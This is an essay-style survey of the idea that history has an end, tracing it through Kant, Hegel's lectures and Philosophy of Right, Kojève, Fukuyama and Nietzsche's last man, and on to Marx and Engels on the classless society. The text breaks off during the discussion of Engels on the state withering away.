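# The end of history from Hegel and Kojève to Fukuyama

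## What it means to say that history has an end

To say that history has an end is to claim that political development has a final stage, an order whose basic principle no later order can improve on. The best-known versions of this idea in the philosophy of history come from Hegel, Marx, Kojève and Fukuyama. On a common but contested reading, the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831) identified the final stage with the modern constitutional state. Karl Marx expected a classless society. Alexandre Kojève, a Russian émigré who lectured on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s, expected a single worldwide state of equal citizens. The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama made the phrase "the end of history" famous in 1989, when he argued in a magazine essay that liberal democracy may be the final form of human government.

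To say that history has an end is to say that the search for a better basic principle of political order stops, though wars still break out and elections still change governments. Many readers take the phrase to mean that nothing important will happen any more, a view that Hegel, Kojève and Fukuyama did not hold. Critics of Fukuyama's 1989 essay cited the fall of the Berlin Wall, the crackdown in Tiananmen Square and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait as proof that history was continuing. Fukuyama (1992), in *The End of History and the Last Man*, replied that he had meant "History" as one connected process of development that takes in all peoples, and that large and grave events would go on after that process ended.

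Fukuyama concedes that the United States, France and Switzerland have injustices and serious social problems, but he attributes these to the incomplete application of liberty and equality. If a country denies some of its citizens the vote, the remedy is more equality, so the case supports the principle. A critic therefore has to find a problem that would remain under full liberty and equality. But anyone can blame the failures of a favoured order on poor application, as communists often did, and if every failure can be explained this way, no evidence could count against the thesis.

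### Goal or stopping point

The English word "end" can mean a goal or a stopping point. The two may differ, because people can pursue a goal they never reach or stop somewhere nobody wanted to go.

Fukuyama has used both meanings of "end". Fukuyama (1989), in *Have We Reached the End of History?*, the first version of his essay, wrote of an "end point of mankind's ideological evolution", which suggests a stopping point. In his later book *Identity*, he explained that he had meant "target" or "objective", not "termination". The National Association of Scholars' *Francis Fukuyama's God That Failed* quotes this explanation and complains that his accounts have conflicted over the years. On the wording alone, the complaint is fair, but the ambiguity was there early. McCarney, in *Shaping Ends*, found obvious support in Fukuyama's text for the usual reading, that history has now finished, but also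 passages that count just as plainly against it.

Whether a setback is evidence against the end of history depends on whether "end" means a goal or a stopping point. A military coup does not refute the claim that liberal democracy is the goal, because a country can move away from a goal without changing it. But if liberal democracy is a stopping point, a country that leaves it for another order and does well for generations is strong evidence that history had not ended.

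### Finality, convergence and permanence

Arguments about the end of history tend to conflate three claims. Finality is the claim that no better principle exists. Convergence is the claim that the world comes to adopt the principle. Permanence is the claim that the principle lasts once a society has adopted it.

The abolition of slavery shows that a principle can be final long before countries converge on it. Hardly anyone now expects to find a better principle on slavery than that no person may own another. If they are right, that principle was already final in 1750, when slavery was legal across most of the Americas and in much of Africa and Asia. Convergence took more than two centuries. Britain's Parliament abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, the United States did so in 1865, and Brazil in 1888. Mauritania, by the usual count the last country to abolish it, did so in 1981.

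At least one gain of the French Revolution was not permanent. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France did not abolish it again until 1848. The principle was no worse in 1803 than in 1795, but it had lost its political backing. This is awkward for the tradition because Kojève, following Hegel, dated the end of history to Napoleon's victory over Prussia at Jena in 1806, which he saw as the victory of the ideals of the French Revolution. In his 1989 paper, Fukuyama responds by listing the abolition of slavery and the slave trade among the work that remained after 1806. His answer is coherent only as a claim about finality, meaning that the right principles had arrived by 1806 even though Napoleon, who carried them across Europe, had restored slavery in the Caribbean.

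Counting regimes cannot show that history has ended, because an arrangement can be widespread and long-lasting without being the best one. Greeks, Romans and many other ancient peoples practised slavery, Aristotle defended it as natural, and it lasted for thousands of years. An observer in 300 BC who counted the states that practised it and the centuries it had lasted would have concluded that it was permanent. An order can also last because its rulers are good at crushing opposition.

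Each claim therefore needs its own kind of support. Finality calls for moral and political argument. Researchers can test convergence by counting, provided that they agree on what to count. Permanence is the hardest to support, since it concerns what people not yet born will tolerate. Fukuyama likewise commits to some claims more firmly than others. He asserts finality outright and expects convergence eventually for most of humanity, though he allows that some countries will fail or lapse. On permanence he mostly asks questions, and he makes the answer depend on whether democratic citizenship really satisfies people.

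Confusing these claims has had practical consequences. According to *Fukuyama's End of History* (2026), a reader on the debate, Fukuyama complained that some neoconservatives, the American thinkers and officials who wanted to use their country's power to spread democracy, had confused where modernization eventually leads with how easily it can be brought about. The dispute included the Iraq War. Even if liberal democracy is the best possible order, it doesn't follow that an army can install it.

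### Why there might be a last stage

The expectation of a last stage rests on a theory of change called dialectic, in which conflicts inside a way of life drive it to change, and a new way of life resolves each conflict while keeping part of the old one.

Religion in sixteenth-century Europe is a good example. Most people believed that a kingdom needs one faith, which its ruler must enforce, and also that faith saves only if it is sincere. These beliefs seldom conflicted while nearly everyone in western Europe belonged to one church, but after the Reformation they conflicted everywhere. Rulers who forced dissenters into the official church got only outward conformity, and in France and Germany they also got long wars. Freedom of conscience under a common law slowly replaced enforced uniformity. It kept the conviction that sincere belief matters, but made it a reason to leave believers alone.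 The actual history was messier, and exhaustion and the interests of princes contributed a good deal to the change. Still, the change has the dialectical shape, because the trouble came from beliefs that the same people held and not from an outside cause such as a plague or an invasion.

If inner conflicts of this kind drive political history, then an order without any would have no cause to change into something else. In his 1989 paper, Fukuyama tests for this by asking whether human life contains any fundamental "contradictions" that modern liberalism cannot resolve but some alternative political and economic structure could. The second condition excludes troubles such as grief and illness, which make people unhappy under every government. The test's weakness is that a contradiction may exist without anyone having found it. A French bishop in 1500 could have looked hard at the religious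 unity of his kingdom and found nothing wrong with it, yet Catholics and Protestants were at war there by 1562.

For Kojève and Fukuyama, the most basic conflict is over recognition, the acknowledgment by others that one is a person of worth. Human beings want food and shelter, as animals do, but they also want other people to value them. Fukuyama connects this desire with *thymos*, Plato's word for the spirited part of the soul, and with ordinary emotions. People feel anger when others undervalue them, shame when they fall short of their own standards, and pride when others judge them rightly. Recognition also has to come from someone whose judgment counts, which is why, in the story Kojève takes from Hegel, a master gets so little satisfaction from his slave's deference.

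Fukuyama uses the desire for recognition to explain why people want a say in government, which economics alone does not explain. If people wanted only prosperity, he argues, they would have been content in Franco's Spain or in South Korea under military rule, where markets worked but citizens had little say. Recognition also gives him a reason to think history could have a last stage. People can always want more wealth, but equal recognition has a limit, because once every citizen has the same rights and standing, no reform can make them more equal. This argument runs into difficulty if some people want others to look up to them, since no society can rank everyone above everyone else.

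### The last man

Friedrich Nietzsche thought that a society which had satisfied everyone equally would be a disaster. The classic picture of such a society is in the prologue of *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, his philosophical tale from the 1880s about a wandering teacher. Zarathustra comes down from ten years alone on a mountain and preaches to a crowd that has gathered to watch a tightrope walker. He tells them that humanity is something to overcome, and that its goal is a higher being, the "overman". When they laugh at him, he tries to shame them by describing the most contemptible person he can imagine, the last man.

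In Zarathustra's speech, the last men have left the places where life is hard. They work for entertainment but take care not to tire themselves. Nobody grows rich or poor, and nobody wants to rule or obey, because it is all too much bother. They quarrel but soon make up, for the sake of their digestion. A little poison now and then gives them pleasant dreams. Anyone who feels differently goes to the madhouse voluntarily. They ask what love is, what longing is and what a star is, and they blink. They claim to have invented happiness. When Zarathustra finishes, the crowd begs him to turn them into last men and tells him he can keep his overman.

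The crowd's answer makes the passage more than an insult. Nietzsche is objecting to a society that succeeds by its own standards, one whose members see nothing left to repair and would vote to keep it. A social order might remove every serious conflict by diminishing people until they have nothing left to fight over, and then its lack of contradictions would not count in its favour. A defender of the comfortable society could reasonably reply that comfort stops nobody from climbing mountains or writing symphonies, and that contempt for ordinary contentment comes most easily to people who have never had to do without it. The strength of this reply depends on whether a society of equals still honours people who excel.

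Fukuyama thought this criticism more powerful than the left's complaint that capitalism recognizes equal people unequally. He also thought it showed that the end of history might not be permanent, because citizens who feared becoming last men might go back to fighting for prestige, this time with modern weapons. Fukuyama (2018) later complained, in *Identity and the End of History*, that his superficial critics had ignored the chapters on the last man. Those chapters make it hard to read the book as a simple celebration.

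### Christian and Kantian background

Christians had long told history as a story with a direction and an end, from the creation to the Last Judgment. The German philosopher Karl Löwith argued in *Meaning in History* (1949) that modern philosophies of history are a secularized version of this story, with the fulfilment moved from the next world into this one. Hans Blumenberg rejected this thesis in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). According to Torbidoni's *Secularization, a valid category?* (2020), he accused Löwith of assuming a content that had first belonged to medieval Christianity. According to the bookseller Blackwell's synopsis of Blumenberg's book, he also objected that Christian doctrine expects an intervention from outside history, while progress works from within it. The dispute is still open, and Detlaf takes Löwith's side in *Karl Löwith's secularization thesis in the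 light of Hans Blumenberg's critique*. Even if Löwith is right, the idea's religious origin would not make it false.

Immanuel Kant sketched a worldly version in 1784, two decades before Hegel's first major book. He proposed in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* that people who pursue only their own quarrels may still move the species toward a goal that none of them intends. They are driven by their "unsocial sociability". They can neither bear their neighbours nor leave them, so they compete and develop their talents, as trees in a forest grow straight by reaching for the same light. The goal is a just constitution within each state and a league of nations among them. Kant doubted that humanity could fully reach it, because every ruler needs a master and every master is another flawed human being. His end of history is thus a goal, not a stopping point. He offered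 it as a guiding thread for reading the past, not as a replacement for the work of historians. He also warned that in a secure peace the vitality of mankind "may fall asleep".

Hegel, Marx, Kojève and Fukuyama put more definite orders at the end of history than Kant did, and they disagreed about what leads there.

| Thinker | Date | Final order | What leads to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegel | 1807–1831 | The modern constitutional state (whether he thought it final is in dispute) | Conflicts within ways of life, through which people come to know themselves as free |
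| Marx | 1848–1875 | Classless society | Class conflict, as productive power outgrows existing forms of property |
| Kojève | Lectures 1933–1939, published 1947 | Universal and homogeneous state | The struggle for recognition, together with work that transforms nature |
| Fukuyama | Essay 1989, book 1992 | Liberal democracy with a market economy | Modern natural science, through war and economic growth, together with the demand for recognition |

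## Hegel: does history end in the modern state?

Kant offered his goal for history as a guide for interpreting the past. Hegel made the stronger claim that reason had actually shaped the past and that a philosopher could show how. He lectured on the subject five times in Berlin between 1822 and 1831, the year he died. He defined world history as "the progress of the consciousness of freedom".

In Hegel's account, this progress has three steps. In the ancient empires of Asia, people knew that one man, the ruler, was free. The Greeks and Romans knew that some people, the citizens, were free, but they kept slaves. The "Germanic" nations, by which he meant the Christian peoples of western Europe, came to know that all human beings are free. Each step is a change in what people know about themselves, and their laws may lag far behind. Christians believed in the equal worth of every soul while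 Rome still had slaves, and serfdom survived in parts of Europe into Hegel's lifetime.

Hegel thought freedom requires both rational laws, which he called objective freedom, and citizens who see for themselves that the laws are rational, which he called subjective freedom. He did not count doing whatever one likes as freedom, since someone who acts on every impulse is controlled by them. In his account, the Asian empires had orderly laws, but their subjects obeyed them as children obey their parents.

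Hegel's scheme leaves out much of humanity. In a chapter of his lectures, reprinted in a journal as *Geographical Basis of History* (2020), he declares that Africa is "no historical part of the World" and drops the subject. A few pages earlier he had said that most of the continent south of the Sahara was almost entirely unknown to Europeans. He relied on the tales of missionaries and travellers, and he wrote of native Americans with the same contempt. This weakens any claim that all of humanity shares one development that ends in Europe, because he excluded other peoples while admitting how little he knew about them.

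### The rational state

Hegel set out the institutions of a free people in the *Philosophy of Right* (1820), a textbook for his students. He called these institutions "ethical life" and divided them into family, civil society and state. As Avineri (1972) points out, discussion has usually centred on the state, but Hegel thought a free person needs all three.

In the family, people belong together through love and do not bargain over their rights. Civil society is the world of work, trade and contract, where people pursuing their own interests come to depend on strangers. It includes law courts, a public authority that supervises markets, and corporations, which are recognized trade associations that look after their members. The state gives citizens a common purpose beyond family feeling and private gain, without which Hegel thought civil society would divide them.

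Hegel's state has three powers: the crown, the executive and the legislature. He called a constitution rational when each power contains the others and all form one whole, and he did not want the powers to check each other as rivals. A hereditary monarch makes the final decision, because someone has to make it. Salaried civil servants, trained and chosen for their ability, apply the laws. The legislature includes a two-house assembly of the estates, the main social groups. Landed nobles sit in one house by birth, and deputies from the corporations and local communities sit in the other. Hegel opposed giving every individual an equal vote, which he thought would make each vote nearly meaningless and leave citizens as a mere crowd.

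Hegel concluded from the French Revolution that freedom needs good laws, a government able to make decisions, and citizens who accept both from conviction. He makes this argument in the last part of the *Philosophy of History*, a book his editors compiled from his lectures. In his view, the revolutionaries had the right principles but lacked that trust in laws and government. He traced the Terror to Robespierre's use of virtue as the test of a citizen, because nobody can prove his own virtue and so suspicion alone was enough to condemn someone.

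Many readers have taken Hegel's rational state for a flattering portrait of Prussia, his employer, a charge Rudolf Haym made famous in 1857. Stewart (1996), in *The Hegel Myths and Legends*, a collection of essays against popular misconceptions, reports that scholars have refuted it repeatedly. Prussian history supports Stewart. King Frederick William III promised a national representative assembly in 1815 but never called one, so in 1820 Hegel was describing a legislature that his own government refused to create. But Prussia did have a powerful monarch and a trained bureaucracy, and Hegel gave both a large role in his state.

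### Passages that point to an ending

The most quoted line comes from the introduction to the lectures: "Europe is absolutely the end of History, Asia the beginning". The British historian Perry Anderson wrote in 1992 that Hegel almost never used the German words for a termination when he stated his conclusions, and preferred words for a goal or a result. The Brazilian scholar Maikon Scaldaferro replied by citing this line, which uses the ordinary word for an end, *Ende*. Scaldaferro is right about the word, but it is less dramatic in context. Hegel is comparing history to the sun, which rises in the East and sets in the West, so Europe is first of all the place where the journey stops. But he adds that history does not circle the Earth, even though the Earth is a sphere, which suggests that he expected no stage beyond Europe.

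Hegel goes further at the start of the lectures' last part. He observes that a historian of Greece or Rome can look back to an earlier people and forward to a later one that took over the leading role. He finds no such successor to the Christian peoples of Europe. Theirs is "the world of completion", he says, and "the end of days is fully come". He says that the only task left since the Reformation has been to put its principle, that human beings are by nature destined to be free, into practice in the world.

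Although these lines sound final, Hegel is describing the arrival of a principle, not the end of history. He places "the end of days" at the time when the Germanic peoples became Christian, then goes on to tell of Charlemagne, the Crusades, the Reformation and the French Revolution, all of which he plainly regards as history. He devotes the rest of the book to the centuries people took to build institutions on that principle.

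The *Philosophy of Right* closes with twenty short sections on world history that follow the same pattern, and Hegel told his students that they contained the plan of the lectures. They describe four realms, the Oriental, the Greek, the Roman and the Germanic, and do not suggest a fifth. In the final section he writes that the long conflict between the spiritual and the worldly has ended in a true reconciliation, which takes the form of the state.

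### Passages that leave history open

Hegel called America "the land of the future", where the burden of world history would show itself, perhaps in a contest between North and South America. He did not think the United States was yet a real state, because a real state arises only when wealth and poverty have become extreme and many people can no longer live as they used to. Discontented Americans could still move west. In the *Geographical Basis of History*, Hegel remarks that the French Revolution would not have occurred if Germany had still had its ancient forests to settle. Once the land was full, he thought, Americans would press together in towns and would need a state on the European pattern. He nevertheless dismissed the subject, because he held that history deals with what has been and philosophy with what is eternal.

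The closing pages of the lectures also leave a problem unsolved. Hegel gave his last course in the winter of 1830–31, just after the July Revolution had overthrown the restored French monarchy. He complains that liberals want all government to come from the express will of individuals, so every ministry meets hostility as soon as it takes office, and the opposition that replaces it meets the same hostility. He says this is the problem "with which history is now occupied", and that history has to solve it in the future. This remark is hard to reconcile with a belief that politics had reached its last form, even though he clearly thought the liberals were wrong.

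Later events have contradicted part of Hegel's diagnosis. He held that no rational constitution is possible in a Catholic country, because a Catholic's conscience would always be at odds with the state. Liberal constitutions had collapsed in Spain, Piedmont and Naples, and he concluded that there can be no successful revolution without a reformation. Spain and Italy have since kept constitutional governments for decades without becoming Protestant.

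Hegel's best-known passage against the idea that history ends is in the preface to the *Philosophy of Right*. He writes that philosophy always comes too late to teach the world how it ought to be, because it can understand a way of life only when that way of life has grown old. He compares philosophy to the owl of Minerva, the bird of the Roman goddess of wisdom, which takes flight only at dusk. A philosopher who believes this should neither predict the next stage of history nor rule one out.

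Hegel also expected states to remain separate and to go on fighting. Each is sovereign, and no judge stands above them. He argued that Kant's league of nations could not act as that judge, because it would depend on the agreement of the same sovereign states it was meant to restrain. States that cannot agree settle the matter by war. Hegel thought war did some good by keeping peoples from stagnating in a long peace, as wind keeps the sea from going foul. Scholars still dispute how much he approved of it. In Stewart's collection, Steven Walt argues that Hegel thought war necessary without glorifying it. Hegel's view in any case rules out the single worldwide state that Kojève later claimed to find in him, but it leaves room for a final principle, because two states that agree on how to treat their citizens can still fight over a province.

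### Poverty

Hegel's account of civil society poses the most serious difficulty for the claim that history ends in the modern state. Even when the market economy he describes is working well, with population and industry growing and fortunes accumulating, work becomes narrower and the people who depend on it fall into want. When large numbers of them sink below the ordinary standard of living, they also lose the self-respect that comes from supporting themselves. Hegel calls these people the "rabble". The name refers to their attitude as well as their poverty, because they feel that society has wronged them and no longer feel bound by its rules.

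Hegel rejects two remedies for poverty. If the rich or public institutions support the poor without work, the poor lose the independence on which civil society rests. If the authorities find them work, output rises, but the problem was already that people could not buy everything produced. Anderson's philosophical study *Hegel's Solution to Poverty* begins from Hegel's conclusion that civil society, despite an excess of wealth, "is not wealthy enough" to prevent excessive poverty. Hegel adds that this pressure drives nations to seek markets and colonies overseas. That only moves the problem abroad, and his remarks on America imply that it will arise there too when the land runs out.

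Several scholars think Hegel had a fuller answer to poverty than this. *Hegel's Solution to Poverty* attributes to Hegel the view that ending poverty requires bringing ethical ties back into economic life, especially into how people consume. *Hegel Human Rights and Political Membership* presents the corporation as his response, because it gives its members a recognized standing that poverty would otherwise take from them. Heisenberg (2021), in *Hegel and the Problem of Affluence*, finds a similar worry about the very rich, whose wealth also harms them psychologically and socially. All three readings have support in Hegel's text, but a corporation helps only its members, and the rabble are people who have lost that membership.

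Poverty of this kind should matter a great deal under Hegel's own theory of change, because it is an inner conflict in which the same economy that makes people independent also takes independence away from some of them. By Fukuyama's test, though, the conflict counts against the modern state only if some other order could resolve it. Hegel proposed no such order, but Marx, who reversed Hegel by explaining political ideas through economic life, thought there was one.

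### Which words are Hegel's own

Hegel never published his lectures on history. Eduard Gans based his 1837 edition of the *Philosophy of History* mainly on the 1830–31 course. Except for parts of the introduction, he worked entirely from listeners' notes. Hegel's son Karl later reworked the edition with material from earlier courses and his father's manuscripts, so two remarks that clash in the printed book may come from different years. Hegel wrote the *Philosophy of Right* himself, except for the "Additions", which Gans took from students' notes and printed after many sections.

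| Passage | Place | Whose words | Bearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| History as progress in the consciousness of freedom | Lectures, introduction | Hegel's manuscript | Either way |
| Europe as "absolutely the end of History" | Lectures, introduction | Students' notes | For an ending |
| "The end of days is fully come" | Lectures, start of the last part | Students' notes | For an ending |
| Four realms, the last of them Germanic | *Philosophy of Right*, §§ 341–360 | Hegel's printed text | For an ending |
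| America as the land of the future | Lectures, introduction | Students' notes | Against |
| Liberalism as a problem for the future | Lectures, last chapter | Students' notes | Against |
| The owl of Minerva | *Philosophy of Right*, preface | Hegel's printed text | Against |
| War between sovereign states | *Philosophy of Right*, §§ 324 and 330–340 | Hegel's printed text | Against a literal stop |
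| Poverty and the rabble | *Philosophy of Right*, §§ 243–248 | Hegel's printed text | Against |

Both of the famous sentences that announce an end come from notes. The notes may well be accurate, but an argument that depends on the exact wording of either sentence is weak. The printed outline, with its four realms and final reconciliation, is better evidence for an ending, and anyone who dismisses the idea as a legend has to account for that outline.

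### Napoleon, Nietzsche and Engels

Hegel was living in Jena and finishing his first major book, the *Phenomenology of Spirit*, when Napoleon's army arrived in October 1806. The day before the Battle of Jena, he wrote to his friend Friedrich Niethammer that he had seen the emperor, "this world-soul", riding out of the city to inspect his positions. The letter helps to explain why Kojève dated the end of history to that battle, but in it Hegel expresses admiration for Napoleon and does not claim that history is ending. In the preface to the *Phenomenology*, written a few months later, he calls his own time a time of birth and compares the new world to a newborn child, far from fully formed.

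By 1831 Hegel's view of Napoleon had cooled. In the lectures, he credits Napoleon with spreading liberal institutions across Europe, but says that nobody had ever shown the powerlessness of victory more clearly. Napoleon, he says, could no more force Spain into freedom than Philip II of Spain could force Holland into slavery.

Nietzsche mocked Hegel in an 1874 essay on the uses of history, writing that for Hegel the summit and end of the world process coincided with his own existence in Berlin. Stewart repeats the joke in a version in which history ends when Hegel gets his professorship, and counts it among the sources of the legend. Readers who pass on the joke usually leave out Nietzsche's next remark, that Hegel ought to have called everything after himself superfluous but did not. Nietzsche's real complaint was that Hegel had taught a generation to worship success, on the assumption that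 whatever wins in history must be rational.

Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, gave a more careful criticism in *Ludwig Feuerbach and the End of Classical German Philosophy* (1886). He began with Hegel's statement that the rational is actual and the actual is rational, which conservatives had read as approval of every existing government. Engels replied that Hegel used "actual" only for what is also necessary. The French monarchy of 1789 had lost its necessity, so it had become irrational and had to go. By the same reasoning, everything actual in human history becomes irrational in time. Engels concluded that no final truth or perfect state can exist, because each stage is justified only for the conditions that produced it.

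Engels thought that Hegel could not follow his own method to its conclusion because he was building a system, and by custom a philosophical system had to end in some absolute truth. Hegel therefore declared his own philosophy to be that truth. In politics he ended, tamely, with the monarchy of estates that Frederick William III had promised but failed to deliver. Engels concluded that the conservative system had smothered the revolutionary method.

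The argument is strong against the institutions. If a conflict within a way of life can make it obsolete, Hegel needed to show that his monarchy of estates had no such conflict, and his own pages on poverty suggest that it did. The argument is weaker against the principle that all are free. Hegel's dialectic keeps part of what it overcomes, and nothing in the method implies that every principle must perish as a monarchy does. The principle might survive each change while people work out better what it requires. Hegel was also more guarded about philosophy than Engels allowed. At the close of his lectures on the history of philosophy, which also survive through editors and listeners, he says that the series of forms of thought is complete "for the present".

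### Three readings

Some readers take Hegel to mean that history actually stops. Stewart traces this reading to two Russian émigrés in France, Alexandre Koyré and Kojève. Koyré argued in the 1930s that Hegel's system would be possible only if history were over, because the meaning of the whole could not be known sooner. Leon Pompa (1991), in *Philosophical History and the End of History*, explains why this seems to follow. Hegel faults other kinds of historian for writing from inside their own time, or for trying and failing to rise above it, as the philosophical historian is supposed to do. But if the truth of history can be known only once reason has become actual in the state, there seems to be nothing left for reason to achieve. Pompa finds this hard to accept, since the present world still seems open to rational improvement.

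The inference has a gap. A person can understand what a practice is for before the practice has achieved it, as doctors know what health is while their patients are still sick. Hegel could likewise know that history aims at freedom without thinking that everyone already had it. He also expected wars, a role for America and a future solution to the problem of liberalism. These expectations count against the literal reading, which commits him to both finality and permanence. In Stewart's collection, Philip Grier argues that Fukuyama took over Kojève's eccentric interpretation as if it were Hegel's own view. Stewart chose the essays to dispel what he calls myths, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, but Hegel's texts support them.

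Other scholars hold that only the principle is complete. Terry Pinkard, in *Does History Make Sense?* (2017), argues that Hegel saw the modern idea that nobody has a natural right to rule over anyone else as a real advance. On his reading, justice is like health, which takes constant effort and is never finally secured. H. S. Harris, another contributor to Stewart's collection, presents Hegel's philosophy of history as a development of Kant's and denies that the end of history in Hegel has anything to do with Fukuyama's praise of Western democracy. On this reading, Hegel considers the principle final but does not promise that states will converge on it, and whether it lasts depends on the efforts of citizens.

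Hegel's remarks on legal codes fit this well. In the *Philosophy of Right*, he answers scholars who objected to writing a code because no code can be complete. The basic principles of law are fixed, he says, but the work of applying them to new cases never ends. An Addition compares the law to a big old tree that puts out more and more branches without becoming a new tree. Hegel was discussing private law, so extending the point to world history is an analogy, though a natural one.

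This reading makes the principle very general. "All are free" is compatible with both Hegel's hereditary monarchy and a republic where everyone votes, but Hegel thought it required his institutions. He assigned women to the family and gave them no part in the state, and most men would have been represented through their trade, if at all. Prussia's monarchy fell in 1918, and German women gained the vote within weeks. If those changes carried the principle further, the state Hegel described was one stage in the principle's development rather than its final form.

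A third group reads Hegel as refusing to talk about the future. Eric Michael Dale, in *Hegel, the End of History, and the Future* (2014), argues that the familiar claim that Hegel announced the end of history is a misinterpretation. Scaldaferro suggests that for Hegel the present is always the end of history, because it is as far as the human mind has come, and that the Europe of the 1820s was the end only because it was his present. Hegel's treatment of the Slavic nations supports this reading. He leaves them out because they had not yet played an independent part in history, and when he raises the question of whether they will do so later, he answers that history has to do with the past.

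Chagas (2025) goes further in *Entre a coruja de Minerva e o manto de Penélope* ("Between Minerva's Owl and Penelope's Tapestry"). He argues that "end" in Hegel means a goal, that Hegel describes no final state, and that every end is also a beginning. His title joins the owl with the cloth that Penelope, in Homer's *Odyssey*, wove by day and undid by night. The owl supports his reading much better than the cloth, which is poor evidence because Hegel mentions it in his preface only to illustrate the mistaken idea that philosophy must start again from nothing every morning.

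On this reading, Hegel makes none of the three claims about the future, and even finality means only that nobody has yet found a better principle. That is too weak, because Hegel called freedom the essence of humanity and said that philosophy deals with what is eternal. He does say nothing about coming events, but he did not regard his principle as merely the latest one.

Hegel can call the principle that all are free final without predicting the future, because in his account of history first one person is free, then some, then all, and no larger group remains. This is a good argument that the question of who should be free is settled. It does not show that his institutions settle what freedom requires, and the fact that he found no remedy for poverty is a reason to doubt that they do.

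## Marx's classless society and the Soviet plan to reach it by 1980

Hegel had no remedy for the poverty that a growing market economy produces. Marx thought he had one, and that historical change was already bringing it about. He expected workers to take over the factories and end the division of society into classes, after which the state would no longer be needed. In 1961 the Soviet Communist Party promised to build this classless society, communism, "in the main" by 1980, and it published targets for steel, meat and housing that anyone could use to check its progress.

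### Forces and relations of production

Marx summarized his theory of history in about a page of the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859). He recalled that he began by re-examining Hegel's philosophy of law and concluded that laws and constitutions grow out of the material conditions of life, which Hegel had called civil society, and not out of the human mind.

The forces of production are the tools, machines, materials, skills and knowledge with which people make things. The relations of production are the ties of control and dependence among these people, such as those between lord and serf or between factory owner and hired hand. Lawyers describe the same ties as property. Marx held that the relations of production form the real foundation of a society, on which its laws, politics and prevailing ideas rest as a "superstructure".

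For a time, the relations of production help the forces to grow. Then the forces outgrow them, and the relations become "fetters". In late medieval Europe, for example, guild rules on who could practise a trade, and with how many assistants, suited a town of small workshops. Once merchants could sell cloth across oceans and one building could hold hundreds of workers, the same rules held production back. France's revolutionary assembly abolished the guilds in 1791.

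In Marx's account, classes fight out this conflict. A class is a group of people who have the same position in the relations of production, and some classes gain from the old arrangement while others gain from its removal. Marx adds that people fight in the language of law, religion or philosophy, and that historians should not accept a period's view of itself, just as we don't judge a man by his own opinion of himself. He would therefore have looked for a conflict over property behind Europe's wars of religion, while Hegel would have looked for a conflict between beliefs.

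Marx thought capitalism had begun to hold back production, as the guilds once had. Its factories regularly produced more than their owners could sell at a profit, so machines stood idle while people who needed the goods had no wages to buy them. Hegel had noticed this too. Marx's remedy was common ownership, which he thought would suit factories where hundreds of people already worked together.

Marx's theory has to explain why the forces of production keep growing. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that they grow because people face scarcity, are clever enough to improve their tools, and seldom give up a better method for a worse one. But a ruling class that lives well from old methods may block new ones for centuries. Marx himself wrote in an 1853 newspaper article that Indian society had no history of its own before its conquerors arrived. If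 so, the growth of production is not a universal law, and the theory is better at explaining the rise of capitalism in western Europe than at showing that every society must follow the same path.

### Why capitalism closes prehistory

Marx wrote in 1859 that capitalism is the last "antagonistic" form of production, meaning the last whose basic arrangement sets people against one another. He concluded that "the prehistory of human society accordingly closes with this social formation."

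In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), which he wrote with Engels, Marx explained why he thought capitalism would be the last class society. Every earlier class that took power was a minority with its own kind of property to protect, so it became a new ruling class. Wage workers are the great majority, own no means of production, and have no class below them. If they take control, they have nobody left to exploit. The argument resembles Hegel's account of history, in which first one person is free, then some, then all.

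Marx used "prehistory" to mean a time when people make their own history without controlling it. The merchants who undermined the guilds, for example, wanted profit and had no plan to create capitalism. People who owned their workshops in common could decide together what to make and how to live. Engels called this change humanity's leap from the kingdom of necessity to the kingdom of freedom.

In his early notebooks, the *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts* of 1844, Marx calls communism "the riddle of history solved", which sounds much more like an ending. Communism would end the estrangement of workers who own neither what they make nor the activity of making it, and who feel at home only when they are not working. But in the same manuscripts he writes that communism as such "is not the goal of human development". He regarded it as the abolition of private property, after which people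 would go on to other things.

In *The German Ideology* (1845–46), Marx and Engels called communism "the real movement which abolishes the present state of things", rather than an ideal that the world must be made to fit. A year later, in *The Poverty of Philosophy*, Marx wrote that once classes had gone, "social evolutions will cease to be political revolutions". He thus expected society to keep changing without anyone being overthrown.

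Marx was confident that societies would converge on a classless society, and he assumed that classes, once gone, would not come back. He made weaker claims about whether communism would be the final stage of history. Engels, in his criticism of Hegel, denied that any perfect society could exist, and to be consistent he would have to say the same of communism. But Marx and Engels never explained what would drive development after class conflict had ended.

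### Two phases of communist society

Marx said the most about classless society in his 1875 *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, comments on the draft programme of a German workers' party. Engels published it in 1891, after Marx's death.

Marx writes that a communist society that has just emerged from capitalism is still "stamped with the birthmarks of the old society". In this lower phase, people receive goods according to their work. Society first sets aside what it needs to replace machinery, insure against accidents, run schools and care for people who cannot work. Each worker then gets a certificate for the remaining hours and exchanges it for goods that took the same amount of labour to make. If society sets aside ten hours out of forty, the worker gets goods that took thirty hours to make.

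Marx did not think pay according to work was fair. A strong worker earns more than a weak one, and a worker with four children must support more people on the same pay than a worker with none. He thought this was unavoidable for a time, because "right can never be higher than the economic structure of society". In the higher phase of communism, people want to work, the division between mental and manual labour has gone, and goods are plentiful. Society can then adopt the rule "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs!"

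Distribution by need depends on abundance, and Marx never defined how much is enough. Factories can make shirts until nobody wants another, but flats with a river view and the best surgeon's time would remain scarce, and wants may grow as fast as output. A society could still meet everyone's basic needs, but it would have to decide which needs count as basic.

### From no classes to no politics

Engels drew the political conclusion in *Anti-Dühring* (1878), a polemic against the Berlin lecturer Eugen Dühring. He defined the state as the organization with which an exploiting class holds down the class it exploits. He argued that when workers take over the means of production in the name of society, that is the state's last independent act. Its interference then becomes unnecessary in one area after another, "the government of persons is replaced by the administration of things," and the state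 withers away. Engels traced the idea to Henri de Saint-Simon, a French social theorist who had predicted that economics would absorb politics.

If a state is by definition a tool of class rule, a classless society cannot have one. But this definition does not settle how much of the state's current work would continue under another name. Engels acknowledged in his 1872 article *On Authority* that public functions would remain, though they would lose their political character. He gave the example of a cotton mill, where the workers must all start at the same hour and each must accept the hour chosen, whether they settle it by vote or through a delegate.

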